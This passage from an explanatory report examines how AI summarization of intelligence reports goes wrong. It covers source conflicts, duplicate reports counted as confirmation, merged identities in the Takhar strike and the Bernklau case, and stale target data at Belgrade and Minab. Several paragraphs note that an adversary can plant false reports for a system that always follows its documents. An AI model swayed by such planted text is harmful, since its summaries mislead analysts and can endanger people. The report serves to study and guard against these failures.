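The net effect of step-by-step reasoning on how models handle conflicts is unclear, because none of the studies discussed here compared the same model with reasoning on and off when documents contradicted what it had learned in training. In the multiple-choice test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so an analyst who saw only the answers would miss some of these warnings. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. *Thinking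 to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps models recall more of what they learned in training. That could help a model reject a lie about the terminal, but it could also reinforce outdated information about Reva.

### When the reports disagree with each other

Reports can also conflict with each other on subjects the model has never encountered. Suppose one report lists 12 workers at the Quay Street workshop and another lists 40. A model summarizing them can give both figures, choose one without mentioning the other, or average them and write "about 26 workers", a claim neither report supports.

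Sun and colleagues gave models two contradictory passages and expected them to present both answers and explain the disagreement. When the contradiction was plausible, scores ranged from 41 to 61 out of 100. GPT-5.2 scored 60, no better than two much smaller open models.

Models choose between conflicting claims partly by the type of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and organizations. Most models favoured government sources over newspapers, and both over individuals. This ranking would be a poor guide for intelligence work, where a well-placed individual may be more reliable than a hostile government's press office.

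The models could also answer "Can't be answered", which was correct because the tables didn't settle the question. When the tables had no named sources, seven of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 3 percent.

These were multiple-choice tests, so they reveal little about whether models average conflicting numbers. An agency could test for this by giving a model two reports with different numbers and checking whether a third number appears in the summary.

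Models may recognize a conflict without mentioning it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible instructions. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72 percent of responses when asked about it directly, but in only 22 percent while doing the task. The gap suggests that software should prompt the model separately to check whether reports disagree before requesting a summary, although the study tested conflicting instructions rather than conflicting reports.

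### How one source can look like three

Repetition can reverse a model's preference between sources. When Schuster and colleagues showed 13 models the same social media user's table twice, all of them favoured it over the government's table. When two users' names appeared above a single copy, the models still preferred the government's. The repeated text apparently mattered more than the number of sources.

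Duplicate intelligence reports, like the five accounts of Dovan's move to Lenz, are harder to spot. Suppose the source who lied about the terminal talks to two allied agencies. Each agency files a report under its own source number, and an analyst copies one of the reports into a database. A search then returns three documents that repeat the same lie.

Counting three reports that repeat one source as three independent reports can cause a large error. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and a source is four times more likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. One report raises the probability to 80 percent, and two more that merely repeat the same source leave it there. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, raising the probability to 98 percent.

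In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested four models with 80 false claims about invented people, attributed to invented news outlets. In some trials, they told the model in a note that all the reports came from one story. The table gives the share of false claims each model judged true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with note | Three rewordings | Three rewordings, with note |
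|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note but overcorrected by rejecting the claims outright, although a single source does not make a claim false. It treated true claims about invented people in nearly the same way. When the researchers added an "Unsure" option, Gemini chose it for every claim with the note, which is a much better answer. These models are small or older, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

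The researchers' text-matching detector linked 92 percent of lightly edited articles to their originals, but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second method, which compared the names in each article, detected most of the reworded articles but only 17 percent of ordinary articles derived from a shared source. These gaps are another reason to record each report's original source.

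Even that record may not be enough. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave too much weight to several medical papers from one clinical trial, even when they could recognize the connection in a separate task. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that instructions to discount copies can also weaken evidence that is not a copy. An earlier study it cites found a reduction of 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds for distinct documents, which would lower a probability of 80 percent by about 2 percentage points at most. It would be safer for software to group reports by original source before the model receives them.

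Using several AI agents to check a claim doesn't solve the problem if they all search the same holdings. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a document collection may supply much less independent information than a reader would expect from three messages.

### What the remedies change

The simplest remedy when a model sticks to what it learned in training is to tell it to trust the documents. In a smaller test with 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told five models to answer only from the document, and all five gave the document's false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6 percent of the time and DeepSeek V3 71 percent. The instruction affects which source the model prefers but provides no new evidence about which is right.

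Contrastive decoding changes how software chooses each token. In a common version, the software runs the model with and without the document, then favours tokens that the document made more likely:

score = (1 + α) × log *p*(with document) − α × log *p*(without document)

Suppose the report of Reva's death names Colonel Sorin as successor. The model gives "Sorin" a probability of 60 percent and "Reva" 40 percent with the report, compared with 10 and 90 percent without it. At α = 1, the adjusted probability of "Sorin" is about 95 percent. The same calculation would raise the probability of "rockets" in a summary about the grain terminal.

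The usual test for such methods doesn't reveal this drawback. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) used passages in which a random name had replaced the true answer and counted that name as correct, so a high score means the model reliably repeats planted falsehoods.

Training on altered documents has a similar effect. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the memorization ratio fell from 27 to 2 percent on familiar questions. Accuracy on unaltered passages rose by 7 points for questions with unfamiliar answers, so the method teaches models to read more carefully, but it also rewards them for accepting whatever the passage contains.

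Wu and colleagues tried to balance the two errors by comparing a model's confidence with and without the document and keeping the answer with the higher relative confidence. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62 to 75 percent. Across both kinds of conflict, the share of answers that wrongly followed the document fell from 30 to 11 percent, while the share that wrongly kept the model's own answer rose from 2 to 9 percent. The method depends on the model having relevant knowledge, so it would help more with Reva or a major port than with Dovan.

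Whether a model benefits from always following retrieved reports depends on how many of them are false. A model might, for example, face 100 conflicts and accept 90 percent of the correct reports and 60 percent of the false ones, roughly GPT-4o's rates. If 10 of the reports are false, it rejects 9 true reports and accepts 6 false ones, for 15 errors. A model that always followed the reports would make only 10 errors, but all of them would come from accepting false reports. Once more than 20 of the 100 reports are false, always following them produces more errors overall. An adversary who knows that the system always follows its documents also has a stronger reason to plant a false one.

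If the software must show disagreements, it does not have to choose between conflicting claims. It could compare the reports claim by claim and show each version with its source and date. A conflict with what the model learned in training should go in a separate note, because a claim without a supporting document does not belong in the summary. In the terminal example, the software would attribute the rocket claim to one source in the summary and warn in the note that the model associates the site with grain exports. An analyst could then check recent satellite images for grain ships.

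This remedy still relies on the model detecting the conflict. Luo and colleagues found that models sometimes reported a conflict even when the document came from a correct answer, but they did not test special instructions that might have improved detection. Analysts who saw too many false warnings would learn to ignore the note, and the most plausible lies might not trigger a warning.

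## How summaries merge two people into one

Two reports that seem to disagree may concern different people with the same name. If one report says a Dovan works in an office in Lenz and another says a Dovan works in a pharmacy in Tarsk, a model might assume they are the same person and write that he changed jobs, that he has two jobs, or that the reports conflict.

### A false biography made of true sentences

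A model could summarize the three invented reports as follows:

> Marek Dovan is a logistics officer of the Northern Brigade (Report 1). He left his warehouse in autumn 2025 and now works from an office in Lenz (Report 2). He will open his pharmacy on Mill Road in Tarsk at eight on Thursday (Report 3).

Report 3 mentions a man called Dovan, the pharmacy, the street and the time. The summary identifies him as the officer only through the word "he", and that link is unsupported. Software that checks each sentence separately can therefore miss the error. The summary gives a time and place to find an officer who runs a pharmacy, but that person may not exist, and the man who unlocks the door on Thursday may be an ordinary pharmacist.

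The error can start with the search. Developers can make a search for "Dovan" accept near spellings, ignore titles such as "Doctor" or "Engineer", and treat known aliases as the same name, so that it doesn't miss reports that use other forms of the name. With each change, the search finds more reports about the right man, but also more about other people. Nicknames can also lead a model to merge two people. If a report mentions a Brigade officer nicknamed "the Chemist", a model that has also received the pharmacy intercept may treat the nickname as confirmation that both describe the same person.

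The details that would distinguish two men, such as a date of birth or a father's name, often appear only once, at the top of a report. When the software splits the report into passages, the model may not receive the one that contains them.

The wording of the request also makes a merger more likely. "Summarize what is known about Marek Dovan" implies that there is only one Marek Dovan, and a biography normally describes one person throughout. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to keep writing "he", even when the next fact comes from a report about a different man.

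### Tests with shared names

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, with an average of 4.6 entries each. For each name, they gave a model five retrieved passages and asked for a short biography with citations. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man involved in American football.

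FActScore, an existing measure, is the share of claims that any Wikipedia page supports, so this biography scores 100 percent. Chiang and Lee's stricter version, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the real person who best fits each group, and counts a claim as supported only if that person's page supports it. In another example, a biography of the explorer John Hemming that included facts about two namesakes scored 100 percent on FActScore and 71 percent on D-FActScore.

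Paid annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would perceive, per biography | People the facts came from, per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama nearly always wrote as if there were one person, although its facts came from 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually wrote separate biographies. Of the two smaller models, Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied more faithfully from the passages, but lower on D-FActScore because it mixed people up more often. An agency that chose a model by counting supported claims might pick the one that merges more identities.

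The test was easier than intelligence work in one respect, because each passage came with its Wikipedia title, which sometimes included a label that intercepts lack, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". D-FActScore can also make a dangerous merger look minor. A biography with 20 correct claims about an officer and one about a pharmacist would score about 95 percent, even if the wrong claim gave the pharmacist's address as the officer's.

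In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested the same weakness with 7,220 questions about shared names, though GPT-4 received only a random 500 of them. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Llama-2-7b merged two men whose terms were a century apart, answering that the senator served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

Lee and colleagues classified an answer as merged if it gave several people's details without indicating whose they were. Even when every document in the prompt was relevant, the five models they tested merged people in 19 to 23 percent of answers. GPT-4 matched every answer to the right person only 39 percent of the time. The models could read individual documents well enough. When GPT-4 had only one document, its output contained 86 percent of the words in the correct answer, compared with 63 percent when it had documents about several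 people with the same name.

When software retrieved five passages for each question, only 1.2 of them on average were among the relevant documents, although a typical question had almost three correct answers. A model may therefore describe one namesake with no sign in the prompt that others exist.

All these models are from 2023 or early 2024, and comparable figures for current models are hard to find. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence, which is encouraging. It tested frontier models on 2,925 questions that required choosing between two scientists. When the models received only the names, they were wrong 2.5 to 37 percent of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. When they also received a profile of each scientist, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst was wrong 3.4 percent of the time.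 But the profiles already separated the facts about one scientist from those about the other, which is the step that goes wrong with the two Dovans.

### A musician and a court reporter

In December 2025 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because Google's AI Overview, the generated summary at the top of its search results, had merged his identity with someone else's. The summary included the false claim that he had been convicted of sexual assault and other offences. According to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted him with the summary and cancelled the concert.

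MacIsaac later learned that the content came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Google and the First Nation apologized. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 but dropped the case in July, as Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

The software apparently needed only a surname and a region to combine the two men, even though MacIsaac is a famous musician whose life is widely written about. Much less would be published about an obscure logistics officer, so there would be less text to contradict a merger. The concert's organizers acted on the summary before discovering the error, although they could have asked MacIsaac or looked up the convictions.

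A model can also merge people who don't share a name. In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau, who had covered the courts in Tübingen for years, asked Microsoft's Copilot about himself. Copilot falsely described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on the widowed. These descriptions fitted defendants in cases he had reported on, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*.

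The computing lecturer Simon Thorne, writing in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), attributes Copilot's error to its training, in which the model learned to associate Bernklau with crime because his name appeared above many articles about it. This is plausible but unproven, because Copilot may also have used the web pages it linked to. Most of the links were irrelevant, and The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* notes that only the fourth linked video was Bernklau's.

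Intelligence reports give a model many chances to merge two people because they name others besides the target. An interrogation report, for example, puts a detainee's name beside acts that the detainee says others committed. If a model attributes those acts to the detainee, its summary could present a witness as a suspect.

These errors can also return after a correction. Copilot's false claims about Bernklau disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, then reappeared a few days later. In the United States, James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews that allegedly said he was serving a life sentence for three murders. Keene alleges that false statements continued through late September 2026, long after he complained, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). His claims remain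 unproven. Deleting a false sentence from one summary will not keep it out of the next one if the software still treats two people as one.

### The Takhar strike

Human analysts have merged identities too, and in 2010 this probably led the US military to kill the wrong man. On 2 September, American aircraft struck a car in an election convoy in Takhar province, Afghanistan, killing ten people. The intended target was Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. *The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011), an investigation for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, concluded that the strike had instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. Amanullah was living openly and campaigning for a nephew who was running for parliament.

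*Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (emptywheel, 2011) quotes passages from Clark's report that explain how the merger happened. Information from a detainee led a US special forces unit to Amin, and the unit began to monitor the phones around him. Amin had been calling a number in Kabul. Analysts came to believe he had taken over that number's SIM card and started calling himself Zabet Amanullah. In Clark's account, they had mistaken a real man's name for an alias. They never checked Amanullah's biography, which would have shown that he was a prominent local figure.

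The military rejected this account. Ten days after the strike, ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) reported that the intended target was in the car and that the information behind the strike was "extremely accurate", though it could not rule out civilian casualties. In May 2011, NATO spokesman John Dorrian maintained in an interview for NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011) that Amin and Amanullah were the same person. He said multiple intelligence sources had confirmed this and the military had tracked the man for nearly six months. The military called its proof iron-clad but would not release it.

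The public evidence strongly favours Clark. Michael Semple, a specialist on the Taliban then at Harvard, interviewed Amin in Pakistan months after the strike. Amin carried identification in that name, matched the details the Americans had, and said he had spoken to Amanullah by phone two days before the attack. In a reply quoted in *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011), the Afghanistan Analysts Network says two other independent sources also supported Amin's biography.

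Secret evidence could in principle outweigh all this. But the six months of tracking add little, because even careful tracking of Amanullah's phone would lead to Amanullah. Members of the unit told Clark that they were targeting the telephones, not tracking a name.

### How much a shared name proves

Analysts can estimate how strongly a shared detail suggests that two records concern the same person. The usual method relies on two probabilities for each field, such as name or town. The first, *m*, is the probability that the field agrees if the records describe the same person. It is below 1 because records contain errors and people move. The second, *u*, is the probability that the field agrees if they describe different people. A field that agrees adds a match weight of

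log₂(*m*/*u*)

A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. The total is the sum of these weights and log₂ of the prior odds, the odds before anyone compares the fields. A total of 0 means even odds, and each additional point doubles them.

Suppose the pharmacy intercept had given the full name Marek Dovan, and that the pharmacist could be any of 400,000 men in the province. One man in 2,000 has that name, and one in 20 lives in Tarsk. Both records also place their man in Tarsk, and *m* is 0.9 for every field.

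| Evidence | *u* | Weight | Running total | Probability of one man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, about 1 to 400,000 | – | −18.6 | −18.6 | 0.0003% |
| Same full name | 0.0005 | +10.8 | −7.8 | 0.4% |
| Same town | 0.05 | +4.2 | −3.6 | 7.5% |

The probability that the officer and the pharmacist are the same man is only 7.5 percent, although a matching full name and home town would convince many readers that they are. Counting gives the same result, since the town should have about ten other men named Marek Dovan (400,000 × 0.0005 × 0.05) and the pharmacist could be any of them. In the original example, the intercept gives only the surname. If one man in 100 has it, the probability falls to about 0.4 percent.

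If both records also gave the same year of birth, which one man in 50 shares, the total would rise to +1.9 and the probability to 78 percent. If the father's name then matched too, and one man in 100 shared it, the probability would rise to 99.7 percent. If the birth years differed instead, the probability would drop below 1 percent.

The calculation depends on the values for *u*, which are easy to set too low. Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, but families tend to live close together, so a name can be more common in one town than elsewhere. If one man in 500 in Tarsk is called Marek Dovan, about 40 men there have that name, and the 7.5 percent falls to 2 percent.

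Phone numbers are especially risky because a match seems almost conclusive. Suppose *m* is 0.5 for a phone number, since people change phones, and an analyst assumes that only one man in a million would share the number by chance. A match would then add 18.9 points, enough to outweigh almost any other evidence. But relatives and colleagues lend each other phones and pass on SIM cards, and analysts sometimes link a number to the wrong person. If the chance of a false match is actually one in 1,000, the match should add only 9 points, and the analyst has overstated the odds a thousandfold. The Takhar analysts may have made this kind of mistake when they concluded that Amin had taken over a contact's SIM card.

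### Resolving identities before summarizing

The obvious remedy is to decide which records belong together before a model writes the summary. Software compares the records, groups those whose match score passes a high threshold, and gives each group an identifier. The model then receives only the reports in one group. This should help, because the models in AmbigDocs did much better with one document at a time, and newer models rarely confused two scientists whose profiles were already separate.

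If an agency sets the threshold for merging records at 99 percent probability and makes 1,000 merges at exactly that level, about ten will be wrong. A stricter threshold prevents some of these errors but leaves more records of the same person separate. In the Dovan case, the software might then fail to connect Report 2 with Report 1, and the summary would still place him in the warehouse he had left.

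Software can reduce this drawback by treating some pairs as unresolved. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark of names from historical sources on the Mongol world, requires models to divide their confidence among "same", "different" and "ambiguous". An intelligence summary could list ambiguous records separately: "An intercept also mentions a Dovan who runs a pharmacy in Tarsk. The reports do not show whether he is the officer." The analyst would still see the lead, and the pharmacy would not become part of the officer's biography.

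Instructions and examples are an easier remedy, but the results are mixed. Lee and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt, each with an answer that covered every namesake. GPT-4's share of merged answers fell from 21 to 13 percent, while the other four models' shares barely changed. Chiang and Lee found no clear benefit from examples with shared names. The answers in their examples described only one of the namesakes, so they didn't show how to keep several people apart.

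None of these remedies works if the database has already merged two people. Suppose a clerk combined the officer and the pharmacist under one identifier years ago. The software would send the model both men's reports as a single group, and the model could accurately summarize a record that lists Dovan as an officer with a pharmacy. A document would support every claim, including the link between the two men. If a model had summarized the Takhar file and written "Muhammad Amin, also known as Zabet Amanullah", it would have accurately reported what the analysts believed.

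A wrong merger also tends to get worse. The combined record has two addresses, two phone numbers and two sets of contacts, so new reports about either man will match it and make it look better supported. An analyst may explain away facts that should raise doubts, for example by concluding that the pharmacy is a cover for Brigade business. If a model's merged summary goes back into the database as a report, later searches may return it as evidence that the two men are the same person.

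To make such mergers reversible, an agency has to keep the original records and note who joined them, when and on what evidence. The summary could then give the reason, such as "The database treats these as one man because of a shared phone number." A reviewer could question that link and look for facts that couldn't be true of one man, such as different dates of birth, simultaneous sightings in two towns or a phone call between the two men. The reviewer could also ask someone who knows the area. Clark told NPR that any local official in Takhar could have confirmed that Amin and Amanullah were different men.

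## Wrong locations and outdated information

A summary can describe the right man accurately but give a wrong location that looks as precise as a correct one, so a planner may choose the wrong building. The model might place him in another village with the same name, change one digit of a coordinate, or give an address he left last year.

### Two villages called Lenz

Report 2 places Marek Dovan in the village of Lenz. Suppose the province has two villages of that name, 40 kilometres apart, and the source meant the smaller one. To map Dovan's location, an analyst or a program has to decide which Lenz the report refers to. Software usually does this with a gazetteer, an index of place names and their coordinates. A language model can also do it from what it learned in training, but it will then probably favour the village that more people have written about.

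Context often makes clear which place a report refers to. Few readers would confuse Tripoli in a report on Libya with the Lebanese city of the same name. But when a report could refer to either of two neighbouring villages, the only clue may be a remark that the drive from the port took 20 minutes. If the search does not return the passage containing that remark, the model can only guess, and a careful summary would name both villages.

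Inconsistent spelling makes the search less reliable. Persian names, for example, have no single English form. In February 2026 a US missile struck a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. The school is "Shajareh Tayyebeh" in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), "Shajarah Tayyebeh" in a report by The New York Times (2026) and "Shajarah Tayyiba" in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. As with Dovan's name, a search for one spelling may miss sources that use another.

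Official transcripts have the same problem. In July 1999, CIA director George Tenet explained to a House committee how American aircraft bombed the wrong building in Belgrade. His prepared text, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), gives the intended target's address as "Bulevar Umetnosti 2". The hearing's transcriber typed "Boulevard Umatnosti 2" and added a question mark. A model summarizing the transcript might well drop the question mark and repeat the misspelled address with no sign that the transcriber had doubted it.

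### One wrong digit

Coordinates avoid the ambiguity of place names, but readers can't tell by looking whether they are right. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so an error of 0.01 degree moves a location about 1.1 kilometres, and an error of 0.0001 degree moves it about 11 metres. Degrees of longitude get shorter towards the poles, and at Belgrade's latitude 0.01 degree is about 800 metres.

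Military staff often use grid references instead. In the system common among NATO forces, a short code identifies a square 100 kilometres across. The first half of the digits after it gives the distance east of the square's southwest corner, and the second half gives the distance north. The reference 4512 6378 means 45.12 kilometres east and 63.78 kilometres north, to the nearest 10 metres. A wrong digit moves the point by one to nine times that digit's place value.

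| Wrong digit in either half of an eight-digit reference | Value of one unit | Possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 km | 10 to 90 km |
| Second | 1 km | 1 to 9 km |
| Third | 100 m | 100 to 900 m |
| Fourth | 10 m | 10 to 90 m |

Large location errors are often less dangerous than small ones because they are easier to notice. Minab lies at roughly 27° north and 57° east, so swapping the two numbers would put the target in eastern Latvia. An error of 200 metres is harder to notice because it leaves the point in the same town, among similar buildings.

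Copying a coordinate from the prompt should be much easier for a model than recalling one from training, but errors are probably more likely when the prompt contains several similar strings. If one report gives 4512 6378 and another gives 4517 6391, the model could start with the first and finish with the second. The result, 4512 6391, is 130 metres from the first position and appears in neither report.

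A model can also fill in digits that are missing from a coordinate. Suppose the last two digits of 4512 63__ are inaudible on an intercept. The model may supply them because grid references normally have eight digits. A random guess would have a 1 in 100 chance of being right and would be off by about 330 metres on average.

Converting coordinates between formats creates further errors. For example, 45°30′ is 45.50 in decimal degrees, because 30 minutes is half a degree. If a model writes 45.30, the point moves about 22 kilometres. Ordinary software does this conversion exactly, so there is no reason to leave it to a language model. Software can also insert the coordinates straight from the report's location field, so the model never writes the digits. The model could still choose the field from the wrong report, but it could no longer mix two positions or invent part of one.

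None of this helps if the coordinate is more precise than the evidence. Report 2 names only the village, Lenz. A gazetteer might give a point in the centre of Lenz to the nearest 10 metres. If a summary used that point as the location of Dovan's office, it could place the office at a church or a school, even though the coordinate matched the gazetteer exactly.

The tests described in the earlier sections did not measure how often current models choose the wrong place or miscopy a coordinate. An agency could measure both with reports whose locations its analysts have already confirmed. It should look at each error separately, because an average can hide large errors. A model that gets 95 of 100 positions exactly right and puts the other five 300 metres away has an average error of only 15 metres, but an error of 300 metres was enough to hit an embassy in Belgrade.

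### How an estimate became a target in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency. A person had estimated the location, and later reviewers treated the estimate as a fact.

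According to Tenet, US intelligence had the directorate's street address but needed coordinates for an attack. In mid-April, staff consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None showed the directorate's building. An intelligence officer then used intersection and resection, land navigation techniques the military teaches for locating distant or inaccessible points. The officer compared addresses from one street to another, according to the official American explanation in Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015). This method gives only an approximate position. The building the officer settled on was the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

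The CIA reviewed the proposed target in three meetings, but nobody questioned how the officer had found it. The target had been misidentified, but the target package contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed that the location was accurate.

Two further checks relied on databases and failed for different reasons. In one, reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in a database, but an analyst had entered the database coordinates as part of the same process. This check, which Tenet called circular, could catch a typing error but not a wrong building.

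The other check looked for embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship near the target. It missed the Chinese embassy because every database that listed the embassy still had it at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away. An intelligence official said in USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* that the 1997 map showed only an unidentified building at the target.

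Tenet argued that correct data on the embassy would have exposed the mistake. That is probably true, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the officer's estimate had fallen on an apartment block, an up-to-date list of embassies would not have helped. A note beside the coordinates explaining how the officer had arrived at them would have been better protection. Tenet similarly concluded that a target nomination in a city should state how confident analysts are in the location and on what evidence.

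American officials had visited the new embassy, some intelligence staff knew where it was, and a 1997 report gave the correct address. But the address was incidental to that report's subject, and nobody copied it into the databases. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, which did not include embassies.

One intelligence officer nearly stopped the strike after learning of the nomination by chance and remembering that the directorate was a block away from the chosen building. On 4 May the officer phoned a counterpart in Naples to raise the discrepancy, and found supporting information that evening, but left for two days of training without passing it on. On returning to work on 7 May, the officer learned that the bombing was due that night and called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. Staff in Europe later said they had understood the officer to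 mean that the building was a legitimate target even if it wasn't the headquarters.

Tenet ran the agency that made the mistake, so this account is not impartial. But the House committee's staff also interviewed the people involved and read the original targeting documents, and the committee's chairman, Porter Goss, described the same basic failures. The main dispute was over what people said in the phone calls.

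A language model could easily repeat the first step of this failure. If a source document says that an officer estimated a position from street numbers, the summary might give only the coordinates. Every digit would match the source, so a reviewer comparing the two documents might approve the summary even though it omits the one detail that should have stopped the strike.

### Three dates for one fact

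The embassy's old address was correct until 1996, so it was outdated rather than made up. To recognize an outdated fact, a reader needs to know when it was true, and the date in a database record may not match that period.

An intelligence record can have at least three dates. In Report 2, Dovan's move took place in autumn 2025 and the source described it on 4 March 2026. A clerk might not enter the account in a database until 20 March. The date of the event shows when the statement was true. The date of the report shows how recently the source could have known about it. The date of entry is mainly useful to an investigator who wants to know what analysts could have seen on a particular day.

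Confusing these dates can make old information look new. Report 1 is a database entry from June 2021, but the sighting of Dovan at the warehouse may date from 2018. If a clerk corrects a spelling mistake in 2025, the software may show 2025 as the date of the last change. Moving old records to a new database could give all of them the same recent date. A model given only this date cannot determine how old the observation is.

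Ranking by similarity does little to correct this, because a date makes up very little of a passage's meaning or wording. The date may not even be in the passage, since databases often store it in a separate field.

The model may then remove any remaining signs that the information is old. A database entry such as "Workplace: 14 Quay Street" has no verb, so the model has to supply a tense. If the analyst asked "Where does Dovan work?", the natural answer is "Dovan works at 14 Quay Street". A model may also cut dates to fit 20 reports into one paragraph. Keeping the date in the sentence, as in "A June 2021 entry gives his workplace as 14 Quay Street", adds only a few words and prevents the error.

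The experiments on conflicting documents don't show how often current models make this mistake. They mostly used documents that researchers had altered to be false, whereas an outdated report was once true and usually reads like any other good report. The Minecraft test used an old copy of a wiki, but it measured what models do when newer information is missing, not which of two versions they choose. An agency could test that choice by giving a model an old and a new report on the same fact, varying whether the dates are in the text, in a separate field or missing, and counting how often the summary presents the old version as current.

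### Ranking reports by age

Developers can make a search favour recent reports by reducing each report's score as it ages. A common method uses a half-life, the time it takes for the score to fall by half:

score = similarity × 0.5^(age / half-life)

Suppose an analyst asks in March 2026 what is at 14 Quay Street. Besides Reports 1 and 2, the agency holds a September 2019 note that a clinic occupies the building's rear wing, as it still does. It also holds a December 2025 report that mentions Quay Street only because workers were repaving it.

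| Report | Age in years | Similarity | Score, half-life of 1 year | Score, half-life of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1: Dovan's warehouse | 4.75 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Note on the clinic | 6.5 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Report 2: furniture workshop | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Repaving of Quay Street | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Without weighting by date, the outdated warehouse entry ranks first. A half-life of one year improves the ranking by putting Report 2 first, but it also moves the note on the clinic to the bottom. If the software passes on ten passages, ten recent but nearly irrelevant mentions of Quay Street would keep the clinic out of the prompt, and the summary would mention the furniture workers but not the patients.

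A half-life of five years works better here, but no single value suits every kind of fact. A report of where a man slept last night may be useless in two days, but a building may house a clinic for decades. Developers could set different half-lives for people, vehicles and buildings. They could also penalize a report for its age only when the agency holds a newer one on the same point. Report 2 would then replace Report 1 on who uses the warehouse, and the note on the clinic would keep its full score.

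This rule can still fail when there is no newer report to replace the old one, for example if nobody has looked at a building since 2019. The summary should therefore include the date of the last check, because the building may have changed since then without anyone reporting it.

### The school in Minab

A Tomahawk missile hit the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran. Death tolls range from 156 (used by Kane and Chaudhry) to 182 (given by Iranian state media, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent). Both counts include at least 120 children.

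Investigators submitted their findings in April, according to the senators' letter, but the Pentagon had not published them by mid-October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a later Bloomberg story that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay unpublished until after 3 November at the earliest. The public account therefore depends on anonymous officials, satellite images and reporters who compared the two.

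The school building was once part of an adjacent Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence was built between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. Later images showed three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls, and the nearby watchtowers were gone. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building a military target in the data it gave to US Central Command, whose officers used it to create the strike coordinates.

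According to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarized by The Decoder, one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. The imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in information. The DIA plans to replace it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but that project is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. The Minab entry was evidently not an isolated lapse, since some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

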